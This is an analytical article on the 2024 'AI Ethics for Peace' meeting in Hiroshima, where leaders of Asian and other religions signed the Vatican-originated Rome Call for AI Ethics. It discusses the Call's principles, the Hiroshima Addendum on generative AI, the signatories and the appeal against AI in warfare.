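# AI Ethics for Peace, Hiroshima 2024: the signing of the Rome Call by leaders of Asian and other religions

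## The Rome Call and the four organisers, 2020 to June 2024

On 9 and 10 July 2024, more than 150 people from thirteen countries met in Hiroshima for a conference on religion and artificial intelligence (AI). On the second day, sixteen new signatories, including leaders of Asian religions, joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of six principles that began at the Vatican in 2020. The figures come from the Holy See Press Office's release *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024).

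The Call grew out of talks between the Vatican and American technology companies. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest and former engineer who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, dates the first contacts to 2016 and 2017. In an interview in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025), he described a private audience in 2019 at which a technology executive took out a marked-up copy of a speech by Pope Francis on young people and digital technology and told him, "we are scared too."

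Five people signed the Rome Call in Rome on 28 February 2020. The Call's *The First Signatories* lists them as Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican body that wrote the Call; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) also counts David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, among the signers, but the official list includes him only as a speaker.

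Benanti told Tews that the organisers chose "Rome Call" over "Vatican Call" because they wanted a non-denominational text, minimally acceptable to everyone. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights three times in the text and never cited scripture, which supports his account.

### The text and what signing involves

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has three parts. "Ethics" requires technological progress to include every human being, aim at the good of each person and of humankind, and care for the planet. It also requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine. "Education" covers school curricula that join the humanities to science and technology, offline services for elderly people, and AI that helps people with disabilities to learn. "Rights" calls for new regulation of high-risk technologies such as facial recognition and ends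 with the six principles.

A shorter version of the principles also circulates. The table shows both versions, mostly in paraphrase. The examples are not part of the Call.

| Principle | Full text | Short version | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | Systems must be "understandable to all" | A bank whose software refuses a loan can give the applicant the reasons |
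| Inclusion | Everyone should benefit and have the best possible conditions to develop | Systems must not discriminate against anyone | Speech recognition works for people who stammer |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and transparently | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does | A named doctor answers for a diagnosis that software suggested |
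| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | Systems must not follow or create biases | Hiring software does not mark women down because a firm used to hire men |
| Reliability | Systems must be able to work reliably | AI must be reliable | A tumour detector works on a new hospital's scans, not only on the test set |
| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | The same | A chatbot does not reveal one user's medical questions to another |

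The drafters call this "algor-ethics", now usually written algorethics, which means building ethics into an AI system from its design onward instead of judging the finished product. FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) quotes a speech in which Benanti described the idea more technically. He argued that algorithms work on numerical values and ethics deals with moral ones, so somebody has to translate moral values into something a machine can compute. For hiring software, that might mean turning "do not discriminate" into a limit on how far the rate of wrongful rejections may differ between men and women. The Call contains no such measure, and its drafters left the translation to the people who build the systems.

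The two versions also differ in strength, most obviously on transparency. The full text requires systems to be explainable "in principle", which allows a system that nobody can yet explain, provided that an explanation is possible. The short version requires them to be "understandable to all", and it is hard to think of a large neural network that would meet that standard. On the day of the first signing, Kahn noted that some of the most effective machine-learning algorithms are very hard for humans to interpret, and that the full text does not specify whether the explanation is for a system's creators, its users or the people its output affects. The short version includes all of them, but engineers do not know how to meet that requirement.

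The short version is also firmer on responsibility, since under the full text a designer can "proceed with responsibility" without anyone being answerable for a particular error. The full text is stronger on inclusion, because it is about everyone benefiting, while the short version is only about discrimination. The full text also varies in force. It describes a "duty of explanation" as something "essential to consider", but in the next sentence systems "must" be able to give individuals information about the logic behind a decision. In *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), Religions for Peace Japan printed both versions together for the Hiroshima meeting, without noting which one binds a signatory.

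It is not clear that either is strongly binding. In *The call*, on the initiative's website, signatories undertake "to follow and comply with" the principles. According to the *Join Us* page, organisations that endorse the Call must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them and bring in other possible signatories, report on what they have done, and give the Call visibility in their own field. They should also have no policies that conflict with it. In return, they join a network and are mentioned on the website.

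The reporting duty is the closest thing here to a check, but it is weak. The page has no deadline for reports, no auditor to read them and no consequence for an organisation that sends none. The 2020 text is even weaker. It has no clause on monitoring, reporting or penalties, and its sponsors express only a "desire to work together" to promote algorethics. As far as the published rules go, a company could sign, change nothing and remain in good standing.

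Kahn expected critics to object to the lack of enforcement, for example in cloud computing. Microsoft and IBM both rent computing power to customers who run their own AI on it, and neither had announced whether it would police those uses. Microsoft had recently won a large Pentagon cloud contract, and Kahn thought some of the work under it might conflict with the Vatican's principles.

In *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, a press release from the 2020 ceremony that the Rome Call site posted in 2022, Paglia, by contrast, insisted that joining has consequences for a company's costs and products. He called the first signing a starting point for a wider movement. Benanti was more modest when he later described the Call to Tews as "like a cultural movement" and conceded that making it operational is a very different matter. His account of what the text can do by itself seems more accurate.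 The drafters did not offer it as a substitute for law, since they called legal regulation indispensable "in some cases".

### How other religions joined

Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021 as an arm of the Academy, and its first major event brought Judaism and Islam into the Call. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, signed at the Vatican on 10 January 2023, and so did the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace's secretary general, Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah. Accounts of the Muslim signatory conflict because the Holy See Press Office (2023) had announced the Forum's president, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, a few days earlier. FAO recorded that he sent a video message and Al Mahfoudh came on his behalf. Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023) also names Weisz and Al Mahfoudh as the new signatories. Paglia, who presented them, had signed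 for the Catholic side in 2020.

The speakers drew on their religious traditions. Weisz told the story of the golem, the clay giant of Jewish folklore that its makers always end up having to destroy, and took from it a duty to ensure that inventions do no harm. Abdallah bin Bayyah quoted the Qur'an on the pursuit of knowledge. But the joint statement at the end of the day was about policy, and on one point it went further than the Call, the voluntary text its signers had just endorsed. According to Catholic News Service, they agreed that "voluntary regulation is insufficient" when technology advances so fast and on such a scale, and that international rules must encourage openness and hold developers to clear ethical principles.

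The Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum formalised their partnership in May 2023, when Paglia visited the United Arab Emirates. Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab newspaper, described a memorandum of understanding on ethical issues in research and development. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi Stem Cells Center hosts Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia* gives the subject more specifically as AI systems.

The Church of England was the next Christian church to join. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for it at the Academy's headquarters on 30 April 2024. Vatican News' *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics* quotes him as arguing that advances in AI "cannot be the sole property of its developers". The network-equipment maker Cisco had already signed by then.

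### The four organisers

Three of the four bodies behind the Hiroshima meeting had already worked together. The Pontifical Academy for Life applies Catholic teaching on the sanctity of life to new questions in science and law, and it has shaped the Church's positions on stem cells, gene editing and cloning. Under Pope Francis it expanded beyond bioethics to migration and technology, which led it to write about algorithms.

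The Mauritanian scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah founded the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace in 2014 under the patronage of the Emirati foreign minister. He also chaired the Emirates' fatwa council. According to FAO, the forum was meant to address crises in the Muslim world by drawing on Islamic theology and law.

The Jewish partner was the Commission for Interfaith Relations of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. The Rabbinate is the state's authority on Jewish religious law, with jurisdiction over marriage, divorce, burial and kosher certification. Its dialogue with the Vatican began with a meeting in Jerusalem in June 2002, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Christian Unity's *Dialogue between the Holy See's Commission for Religious Relations*.

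Religions for Peace Japan, the newcomer among the organisers, began in 1972 as a committee for international issues, with the backing of the Japanese Association of Religious Organizations. Religions for Peace Asia's *Religions for Peace Japan* (2019) puts nuclear abolition first in its list of the group's causes, ahead of the environment and refugees. Yoshiharu Tomatsu, a Buddhist priest of the Jodo Shu school and abbot of a Tokyo temple, had chaired the group since September 2022.

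Andrea Ciucci, the Catholic priest who helped coordinate the meeting and is secretary general of the RenAIssance Foundation, said that bringing Muslim and Jewish representatives together was not easy. The war in Gaza was in its tenth month. In Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024), he explained that they could meet because the subject was practical. He joked that if religions sit down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive", but said they can all sit down to do something for the betterment of humanity.

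The practical subject seems to have helped. The Chief Rabbinate and the Vatican had also found common ground on a practical question in 2023, care for the terminally ill, and at the January signing each speaker had argued from his own tradition without asking the others to accept it. But the subject was probably not the whole explanation. Weisz and the Forum had a working relationship from before the war, and the Emirates had had diplomatic relations with Israel since 2020. A Muslim body from a country without such ties might have been much less willing to take part.

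### Why Asia, and why Hiroshima

On the day of the Abrahamic signing, Paglia announced an Asian one for July 2023 in Japan, but it took place in July 2024. In early 2024 he gave India's Catholic bishops in Bengaluru the new date and a reason for taking the Call to Asia. According to AsiaNews' *Artificial intelligence and ethics* (2024), he told them that AI is a global phenomenon that very different cultures must regulate together, and that it "is made with Chinese and African minerals, Western ideas and Indian CEOs".

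The Call also needed Hindus and Buddhists if it was to speak for most believers in every region. The joint statement of January 2023 had supported religious leaders' claim to a say in public affairs by citing the figure that about 80% of the world's people identify with a faith. Christians, Muslims and Jews together make up well under 80%.

The organisers chose Hiroshima mainly for its symbolism. In its advance notice of the meeting, the Holy See Press Office described the city as a testament to "the consequences of destructive technology" and to the search for peace. Benanti (2024) developed the comparison in an article for the Italian newspaper *Avvenire*. He retold the story of Sadako Sasaki, who was two when the atomic bomb fell on the city, developed leukaemia years later and folded some 1,300 paper cranes before her death in 1955. He wrote that AI does not reduce buildings to ashes,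 but that generative AI, which produces text and images, could dissolve the trust that lets people live together. The organisers prepared an addendum to the Call on generative AI.

The mayor, Kazumi Matsui (2024), gave a more practical reason in his letter of welcome. The G7, the group of large industrial democracies, had held its summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, and he expected the city's name to bring the religious meeting wider coverage. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace discusses preparations for conference on AI* (2024) also linked the conference to the G7, presenting it as part of the "Hiroshima AI Process", the group's effort on AI governance. That looks like an overstatement, because the organisers' advance notice does not mention the G7.

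The comparison with the bomb also went beyond the document the organisers were asking people to sign. The 2020 text mentions peace once, in a sentence about digital security, and does not mention weapons.

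## 9 July 2024: the speeches and the addendum on generative AI

The first day was a working conference at the International Conference Center in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. The programme from Religions for Peace Japan (2024) sets aside fifty minutes for opening speeches, half an hour for Benanti on generative AI and twenty minutes for a United Nations envoy. Sessions on science, business, governance and the views of different religions fill the rest of the day.

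Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, spoke by video message, according to an August press release from Religions for Peace Japan (2024). Karen Makishima, a former digital minister, spoke in person. It is unclear whether Abdallah bin Bayyah attended. The Holy See Press Office quotes his opening speech, but a photo caption in The Jewish Link's *The Future of Ethics in AI* (2024) names his son Al Mahfoudh among the participants. In 2023 bin Bayyah sent a video and his son signed, so the same may have happened in 2024.

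### The opening speeches

All four organisers wanted AI to serve people, but they differed on where the ethical problem lies. Paglia argued that AI is a great tool that people have to guide towards the good from the moment they design it. Similarly, Bin Bayyah wanted AI systems and products to be morally sound as well as technically advanced, because AI mixes "interests, harms, and benefits". He thought achieving this would take continuous joint work.

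Tomatsu was more concerned with how AI is used. His organisation works for equality and mutual respect, and he observed that the new tools could support both or, "when used for other purposes, greatly undermine them". This was a short greeting, and he was probably not arguing with Paglia, but the difference affects what a developer is responsible for. If everything depends on the purpose, a company can build a system and leave the ethics to its customers, which algorethics is meant to rule out.

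Weisz was the most enthusiastic of the four. At the Vatican in 2023 he had used the golem as a warning, but in Hiroshima he described AI as "a conduit for deepening our connection to the divine" and expected it to advance medical research and widen access to education. In the English press release he concludes that AI "strengthens our faith in God" by opening ways to explore creation. The Japanese version (Religions for Peace Japan, 2024) omits that sentence. The translators may have cut it to save space, though a claim about God and creation would also have been an odd fit for Buddhist readers.

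Benanti then presented the addendum, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, gave a keynote. Gill praised the Call but did not commit the UN to anything. He said it "embodies the spirit needed for global AI governance" and aligned with the Secretary-General's own efforts. He also thought it timely, since the UN was to hold its Summit of the Future that September.

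For the science session, the programme lists Lisa Schirch, who teaches peace studies at the University of Notre Dame; Jeremy Wertheimer of the Broad Institute, a research centre of Harvard and MIT; and the Turin physicist Mario Rasetti. The organisers' press release does not quote any of them.

### Microsoft, IBM and Cisco

The programme gave each company fifteen minutes to show how it put ethical AI into practice. IBM was the most specific. In its press release, IBM (2024) named its 2018 Principles for Trust and Transparency and an AI Ethics Board, which uses guidelines, training and risk assessments to oversee the company's development and use of AI. It also cited watsonx, its platform for business AI, and Granite, its family of language models. According to IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*, the company had recently made Granite models open source.

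Outsiders can check some of this, since anyone can download and test an open model. The board is harder to judge because IBM gave no example of a product the board had changed or stopped. None of these practices was new in Hiroshima, and the 2018 principles are older than the Rome Call. These practices are good evidence that what IBM does fits the Call, but much weaker evidence that the Call changed what IBM does.

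Dario Gil, IBM's director of research, also cited the AI Alliance to argue that very different institutions can work together on AI. IBM co-founded the group in December 2023 to promote open-source AI, and by July 2024 it had more than 100 members, including Meta, Sony and NASA. Gil called the technology "just a reflection of its makers" and concluded that it needs governing as people do.

Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke about harms in more detail. Ichikawa (2024), in *Religious Leaders, Academic Experts, and Tech Leaders Discuss AI Ethics for Peace*, gives the fullest account of his speech, though parts of the account are written in the first person as Microsoft and seem to come from the company. Smith argued that every technology can be both a tool and a weapon. He said that people used the atom as a weapon before they used it as a tool, but that AI began as a tool and must be kept from becoming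 a weapon.

He then described three goals. The first was to spread AI's benefits more widely than those of electricity, which nearly 700 million people still lack almost a century and a half after Edison's light bulb. The second was to guard against misuse. He said people had already used AI to mislead voters, commit fraud and make sexual images of women without their consent. The third was sustainability. Microsoft was trying to use less energy and water in its data centres and to build with low-carbon materials.

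The work on data centres is a concrete practice, although Ichikawa gives no figures for it. On misuse, Ichikawa reports only that Microsoft was working with religious leaders to anticipate and solve the problems, and does not describe a safeguard in any Microsoft product.

Dave West, Cisco's president for Asia Pacific, Japan and Greater China, offered general support. He said he was proud to be part of the Call and wanted participation to be as broad as possible. He described Cisco's business as building the networks and security infrastructure that AI runs on. Cisco's *In Hiroshima, a call for peaceful, ethical AI* presents the aim of the meeting as ensuring that AI, unlike atomic energy, serves only peace and human advancement. None of the three companies' published statements addressed Kahn's 2020 question of whether they would police what customers do with their technology.

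One remark from the meeting suggests how at least one executive might have answered. In August, Tomatsu told Kishida that Smith had told him companies would go on developing the technology, but society as a whole should think about how to use it and religious people should speak up. In a Religions for Peace Japan newsletter (2024) that November, Tomatsu attributed much the same remark to Gil. In this version, Gil added that IBM had already invested about five trillion yen (a little over $30 billion) in AI and could not stop the innovation. Tomatsu was speaking from memory both times, and both men may have made the point.

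Whoever said it, the remark fits badly with the document their companies had signed. It implies that development will happen anyway and that only use is open to ethical debate. Paglia had opened the day by insisting that ethics has to come in at the design stage, which the companies control. Tomatsu, however, described the remark to Kishida as an invitation and does not seem to have taken it as a refusal. He has a point, since a company that asks for outside views on use at least concedes that it should not decide alone.

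No Japanese company took part. Tomatsu recalled in the newsletter that Smith had also asked him about this, and whether his organisation was lobbying Japanese businesses.

### The afternoon

Kathy Matsui, a professor at Seisen University in Tokyo, moderated the session on governance. The programme lists two speakers: Jimena Viveros, chief of staff to a judge of Mexico's Supreme Court, and Eriko Hibi, who directed FAO's office in Japan. Hibi spoke about farming, where she expected AI to improve agricultural methods, make supply chains more efficient and give small farmers better data. The organisers' release does not report what either speaker proposed for governing AI.

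The day ended with ninety minutes on how different religions see AI ethics, the longest session on the programme. It is also the least documented. The programme lists its moderator, Russell Rook of the Good Faith Partnership, but none of its speakers, and the organisers' press release quotes no one from it.

The closest thing to a record is a discussion among five Japanese participants, which Religions for Peace Japan held online in October 2024 and printed in its November newsletter. Murakami, a Shingon Buddhist priest who took part, remembered a lively exchange about ethics, ways of living and attitudes to life, in which many of the religious speakers argued for having few desires because they saw greed as an obstacle to peace. Murakami placed this exchange in Matsui's session, but the description would fit the interfaith session equally well.

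The five also gave their own views. Taishi Kato, a Shinto priest, thought religion could contribute a longer sense of time. He argued that visiting a shrine reminds people that they belong to a long history and do not control the world. Murakami doubted whether AI could accompany someone through life, death and what comes after, as a priest does. Murakami also raised an objection common in Asia and Africa, that AI is only the start of a new structure of domination. Yoshinori Shinohara, the group's secretary general, linked this to mass surveillance, in which a few powerful people hold information about everyone else.

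The point about domination is the most serious challenge to the day's mood, and no speaker answers it in the published speeches. Wider access to AI would not resolve it, because a country can have excellent access to a technology that other people own. But these are the recollections and opinions of five people from one national committee, and they do not show what the Hindu, Zoroastrian or Bahá'í participants thought.

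### The Hiroshima Addendum

Benanti's subject that morning was why generative AI needed a text of its own. The worry about trust that Benanti set out in *Avvenire* helps explain why the Addendum is strongest on whether people can tell what is real. (Religion News Service reported that he presented the Hiroshima Appeal, but that was the following day's text against war.)

Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* is about 400 words long. It applies each of the Call's six principles to generative AI, under the heading "a renewed understanding of principles" in the PDF version. The Addendum's legal and practical status is unclear. The organisers had promised in their advance notice that it would become "an integral part" of the Rome Call, while AsiaNews' *Religions and Big Tech in Hiroshima for an ethics of artificial intelligence* described it as a complement to the 2020 text. It has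 no clause on whether it binds earlier signatories such as Microsoft and IBM, which had signed the Call four years before.

To see what the six paragraphs would do, suppose someone uses a video generator to fake a video of a well-known Buddhist abbot insulting Muslims and posts it on social media, where thousands of people share it.

Transparency changes the most. In the 2020 text it mainly meant explaining how a system reaches a decision. In the Addendum it means that anything a machine generates, however lifelike, "must be immediately recognizable to each user". The Call already required that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and the Addendum extends this from conversations to content. The fake abbot would need a label, and "each user" must include the people who watch the video, since the person who made it already knows. It is not clear whether the company that made the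 generator, the person who posted the video or the platform would have to attach the label, or how much editing turns a real recording into a generated one.

The Addendum uses the name accountability for the principle that the 2020 text called responsibility, and applies it to provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. It calls for standards to certify the source and authenticity of digital content and for a reliable way to trace the history of images, video and audio. One way to do this is for a camera or generator to attach a digitally signed record to each file, for editing software to add each change, and for a viewer's software to check the signatures.

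In the abbot's case, such a record might identify the generator but not the person who typed the instructions. It would also be lost if someone filmed the screen or removed the data from the file. A forger has good reason to do this, so labels work best when a video's maker is not trying to deceive anyone. Provenance is probably more useful for confirming that a video is genuine. The abbot's temple could sign its videos, and viewers could then treat an unsigned one with suspicion.

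Lawmakers have since turned parts of these two principles into binding rules. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. The European Union's AI Act, published three days after Benanti's talk, requires makers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, although the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. These laws specify who must label content, which the Addendum does not, but forgers can still remove the labels.

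On inclusion, the Addendum adds respect for cultures, traditions and languages, which it describes as "intangible human heritage". This goes beyond the 2020 principle, which was about everyone benefiting, and it matters because a model trained mostly on English text can represent other traditions badly. In the example, however, it conflicts with the other principles, because a generator that better reproduces the abbot's dialect, robes and manner of preaching will produce a more convincing fake. The Addendum gives no guidance on what to do when two principles conflict.

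The Addendum mostly restates the principles of impartiality and reliability. It says generated content must not perpetuate or amplify existing biases, which would count against a video designed to stir up hostility between Buddhists and Muslims, but it contains no test for bias. Reliability requires "special attention" to how dependable and robust the systems are, but a generator that produces a flawless fake every time is reliable in the ordinary sense. The principle helps the abbot only if it also covers the safeguards that should have blocked the request, which the Addendum does not mention.

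The Addendum covers security and privacy in a single sentence, about protecting "users in the face of the great power of these systems". Read literally, that sentence protects the privacy of the forger, who used the video generator, but not that of the abbot, who never did. It also leaves out the women in Smith's example, whose faces other people had put into sexual images. A rule against generating a realistic likeness of a person without consent would have covered both cases, but the Addendum does not contain one.

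## 10 July 2024: who signed, what they said, and the appeal against war

On the second morning the meeting moved from the conference hall to the Peace Memorial Park. The programme from Religions for Peace Japan began with prayers and twenty minutes of testimony from an atomic bomb survivor named Yoshida. The participants then had ten minutes to adopt the Hiroshima Appeal, a text against war and nuclear weapons, before they walked to the cenotaph for the bomb's victims and laid flowers. The route then led past the Flame of Peace and the Children's Peace Monument, which Sadako Sasaki's death inspired, according to Religions for Peace Japan's advance release.

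The signing took place outdoors, near the park's clock tower. Music students were to play a flute quartet, Paglia was to read a message from Pope Francis, and Taro Kono, Japan's digital minister, was to give a short greeting. That left thirty-five minutes for sixteen signatories, or about two minutes each, including any declaration they chose to make before signing. The participants kept a moment's silence before the ruined dome that commemorates the 140,000 people the bomb killed, according to the news agency AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024).

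### The sixteen signatories

On 9 July the organisers announced that sixteen religious leaders would sign. In August Religions for Peace Japan counted sixteen people from thirteen organisations, made up of eleven religions and two universities. The organisers did not name the sixteen in either release, or in the one they issued on the day. The Rome Call website has a page on the ceremony with dozens of photographs and no names. Its list of endorsers includes Jimena Viveros, who was on the previous day's programme, but none of the known signatories. But that list is for individuals, and most of the sixteen probably signed for organisations.

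AFP identified several of the signatories, mostly by the office they held, and Queens Jewish Link's *Multifaith alliance of global religious and technology leaders signals commitment* adds an American rabbi.

| Signatory | Religion | Organisation and country | Evidence of signing | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The president | Buddhism | World Fellowship of Buddhists, Thailand | AFP reports it | None reported |
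| At least two leaders | Shinto | Unknown, presumably Japan | AFP reports it | None reported |
| The secretary general | Bahá'í | Bahá'í International Community, international | AFP reports it | None reported |
| Bhai Sahib Mohinder Singh, chair | Sikhism | Guru Nanak Nishkam Sewak Jatha, United Kingdom | AFP reports his speech at the ceremony | The Call "provides a much-needed global moral check" |
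| Rabbi Ari Berman, president | Judaism | Yeshiva University, United States | Queens Jewish Link reports that he went to Hiroshima to sign | The Call is a mandate "born of universal moral principles" |

That makes at least six of the sixteen, only two of whom are named. Singh almost certainly signed, because the programme reserved the declarations for signatories. The evidence that Berman signed is weaker. Queens Jewish Link dates the start of the meeting a day early, wrongly says that Jewish and Muslim leaders founded the Call in 2020, and wrongly lists Google as a signatory. The Google mistake may have arisen because Jeremy Wertheimer, a former vice president there, travelled with Berman. But Religions for Peace Japan's count of two universities supports the claim that Berman signed, since Yeshiva is a university. The other university is unknown.

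Singh also told the ceremony that AI "should never, ever exploit or destroy God's creation". He described the Call as a check, which was generous because nobody audits the signatories. It could still work as one if believers publicly held companies to it, and he may have meant that. Berman thought that Jews had been debating such questions within their tradition for millennia and would apply the values of the Torah to new ones. He also valued the alliance as a statement of unity between faith and industry at a time of polarisation and rising antisemitism.

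The religions of the other ten are harder to establish. The Holy See Press Office named Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and Bahá'í among the faiths "of the Eastern world" that signed. Religions for Peace Japan posted a Holy See Press Office release on its website with that sentence rewritten. The rewritten sentence added Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism, dropped Zoroastrianism, and replaced "the Eastern world" with "religions in Asia including Japan". Both lists end with "many other", so they do not contradict each other. AFP's report confirms the Shinto and Sikh additions. The Vatican's version oddly left out Shinto, the host country's own religion. No signatory's name or office is known for Hinduism, Confucianism or Zoroastrianism.

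The total of eleven religions is also difficult to reconstruct. The two lists together contain seven. Adding Christianity, Judaism and Islam makes ten, which leaves one unknown. If those three are not counted, four religions are missing, which would be a lot to leave out of a release meant to advertise the range of faiths. Religions for Peace Japan reached thirteen organisations by adding eleven religions to two universities, which works only if each religion sent exactly one organisation or if "religions" here means religious organisations. The second reading is quite plausible, since AFP reported several Shinto leaders. The "Eleven World Religions" in the Vatican's release would then be eleven organisations, some perhaps from the same religion.

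Sources differ on whether the sixteen included any Christians, Jews or Muslims. The Holy See Press Office wrote that leaders of Asian faiths signed "accompanied by" leaders of the Abrahamic religions, which could mean that the Abrahamic leaders also signed or that they only stood alongside. Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024) reports that both groups signed. AFP reported that Christians, Jews and Muslims had already joined, and IBM welcomed only "eastern religious leaders". Paglia had signed in 2020 and Weisz in 2023, so neither would count as a new signatory.

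If Berman signed, the sixteen new signatories were not all from Asian religions. AFP counted "more than a dozen" leaders from religions with roots in Asia at the ceremony. If all of them signed, at most three signatories came from other religions. Most likely, the new signatories were overwhelmingly from Asian religions, with Berman and perhaps one or two more from elsewhere.

### Whom the signatories could speak for

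The Holy See Press Office concluded that the signatures made the Call's platform "representative of most people on the planet". It said that leaders representing all major religions had signed, and cited a figure from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, that 85% of the world's people identify with a religious tradition. Ichikawa repeated the passage almost word for word and wrote that the leaders in Hiroshima represented "billions of faithful".

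The 85% figure measures religious affiliation. Pew compiles such figures from censuses and surveys that ask people which religion, if any, they belong to. A man who answers "Buddhist" because his family's graves are at a temple counts the same as a monk. His answer does not show whether he has heard of the World Fellowship of Buddhists, let alone what he thinks about AI. The number is also uncertain. The Abrahamic leaders used about 80% in January 2023, and Pew later estimated about 76% for 2020. Any of these figures is most of humanity, but the argument wrongly assumes that a religion's believers support the Call once one of its leaders has signed it.

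That assumption is better for some religions than for others. It is strongest for the Bahá'ís, who elect a single worldwide governing council and have the Bahá'í International Community as their official representative at the United Nations. The Community's secretary general can speak for the faith as few other religious leaders can speak for theirs, though there are only several million Bahá'ís.

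The World Fellowship of Buddhists is a federation of Buddhist organisations from many countries. Its president can speak for the federation, but no monk or lay Buddhist has to follow what the president signs. Singh leads a Sikh charity based in Birmingham. He may have considerable personal influence, but the highest seat of Sikh authority is the Akal Takht in Amritsar. Hindus have no central authority.

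A Shinto leader can agree with six principles on AI, but it is not obvious in what sense the religion has then agreed to them. In the October discussion that Religions for Peace Japan printed, the priest Taishi Kato explained that shrine Shinto has no doctrine or scripture. He thought it had lasted because people share physical experiences, such as carrying a portable shrine together at a festival without anyone explaining why.

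Queens Jewish Link described Berman's delegation as having "represented Judaism", alongside the Chief Rabbinate. Both are Orthodox institutions, and most American Jews are not Orthodox. The earlier signatories also could not speak for everyone in their religions. The Abu Dhabi Forum cannot commit nearly two billion Muslims, who have no common leadership. The Catholic Church's hierarchy can commit the institution, but it cannot determine what more than a billion Catholics think about facial recognition.

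It would have been much easier to defend the smaller claim that people who disagree about God, creation and what happens after death read the same principles and found nothing they had to reject. Benanti had wanted a text that everyone could minimally accept, and the Hiroshima signing was a fair test of that, though not a very demanding one, because hardly anyone, religious or not, is against reliable and unbiased machines. Agreement on a harder question, such as whether a hospital may use a diagnostic system that nobody can explain, would have meant more.

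The signatories also have a large audience that trusts them, unlike most people who write AI principles. Tomatsu told Kishida in August that he wanted to discuss AI with temple members and other believers in daily life. Those discussions could eventually give some substance to the claim to represent believers. But they had not yet happened, and neither AFP nor the organisers mentioned any consultation with ordinary believers before the signing.

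### The Hiroshima Appeal and the Pope's message

The Rome Call does not deal with weapons, so the meeting needed a separate text to address war. Religions for Peace Japan reported that the participants adopted the Hiroshima Appeal unanimously. The Holy See Press Office credits all four organisers with presenting it, while Religion News Service credits only Benanti. The emphasis on nuclear abolition, the Japanese hosts' foremost cause, suggests that they had a large part in drafting it. The text was written in advance. It refers to the signing ceremony in the past tense, although the programme scheduled the appeal's adoption more than an hour before the first signature.

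Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal* starts with the atomic bomb, an example of people using the "leading-edge technology" of their time for military purposes. AI is today's leading-edge technology. The appeal then cites 56 conflicts under way, the most since the Second World War, and at least 90 countries involved in fighting across borders. It argues that these divisions are raising the risk of nuclear war and that AI is already part of much of modern warfare.

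The comparison with the bomb is reasonable as a warning but less useful as a guide to what to do. Governments could, at least in principle, abolish nuclear weapons and verify that they had done so, because the weapons need scarce material and a large industrial programme, and inspectors can count warheads. AI is software that anyone with the files can copy, and a program that recognises objects in photographs can sort fruit or find tanks, so governments would have to police its uses, which are much harder to see.

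The Appeal identifies two military dangers. The first is lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The English text says that drones and unmanned boats with AI-enhanced autonomy are carrying out attacks as such weapons on various battlefields, and that they "enable attacks to occur without the intervention of human judgment". The Japanese text from Religions for Peace Japan says only that the weapons could lead to such attacks.

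The Japanese wording is better. Suppose a soldier picks out a vehicle on a screen and launches a drone at it, and onboard software keeps the drone on course after jamming cuts the radio link. The drone has a good deal of autonomy, but a person chose the target. If the same drone flies over an area and attacks whatever its software classifies as an enemy vehicle, nobody chose that particular target. The drafters treat greater autonomy as if it always meant that nobody chose the particular target.

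The other danger is that governments might let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, "without human involvement". The Appeal calls this a real danger but gives no evidence for it, and the United States, Britain and France had already declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of such decisions. The Appeal's wording does not cover a less extreme case that seems more likely, in which an early-warning system reports that missiles are almost certainly on their way and a president has a few minutes to respond. The president would formally make the decision, but would rely on a machine's assessment without time to check it.

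Pope Francis's message comes closer to it. *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (Francis, 2024), most of which repeats his speech to the G7 leaders that June, distinguishes between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose by picking one of several options using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A decision also takes practical wisdom, which he called *phronesis*, after the Greek philosophers, and he thought decisions must always remain with a person. He asked for "proper human control" over the choices AI programs make. A president who can only accept or reject an alarm within minutes arguably does not have that control, even with the power to order a launch.

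Shinohara expressed a similar idea in the October discussion. He took human dignity to mean self-determination, people's right to decide their own affairs, and wanted religious leaders to insist that AI respect it.

The Appeal is based on the Golden Rule in its negative form: "what you do not want done to yourself, do not do to others". Confucius used nearly the same words, and the Appeal presents the rule as one that many religions share, including those with long traditions in Asia. It gives believers a common reason to oppose war without having to agree on theology. The rule does not settle every case, because someone whose city is under attack might well want others to use AI weapons to defend it.

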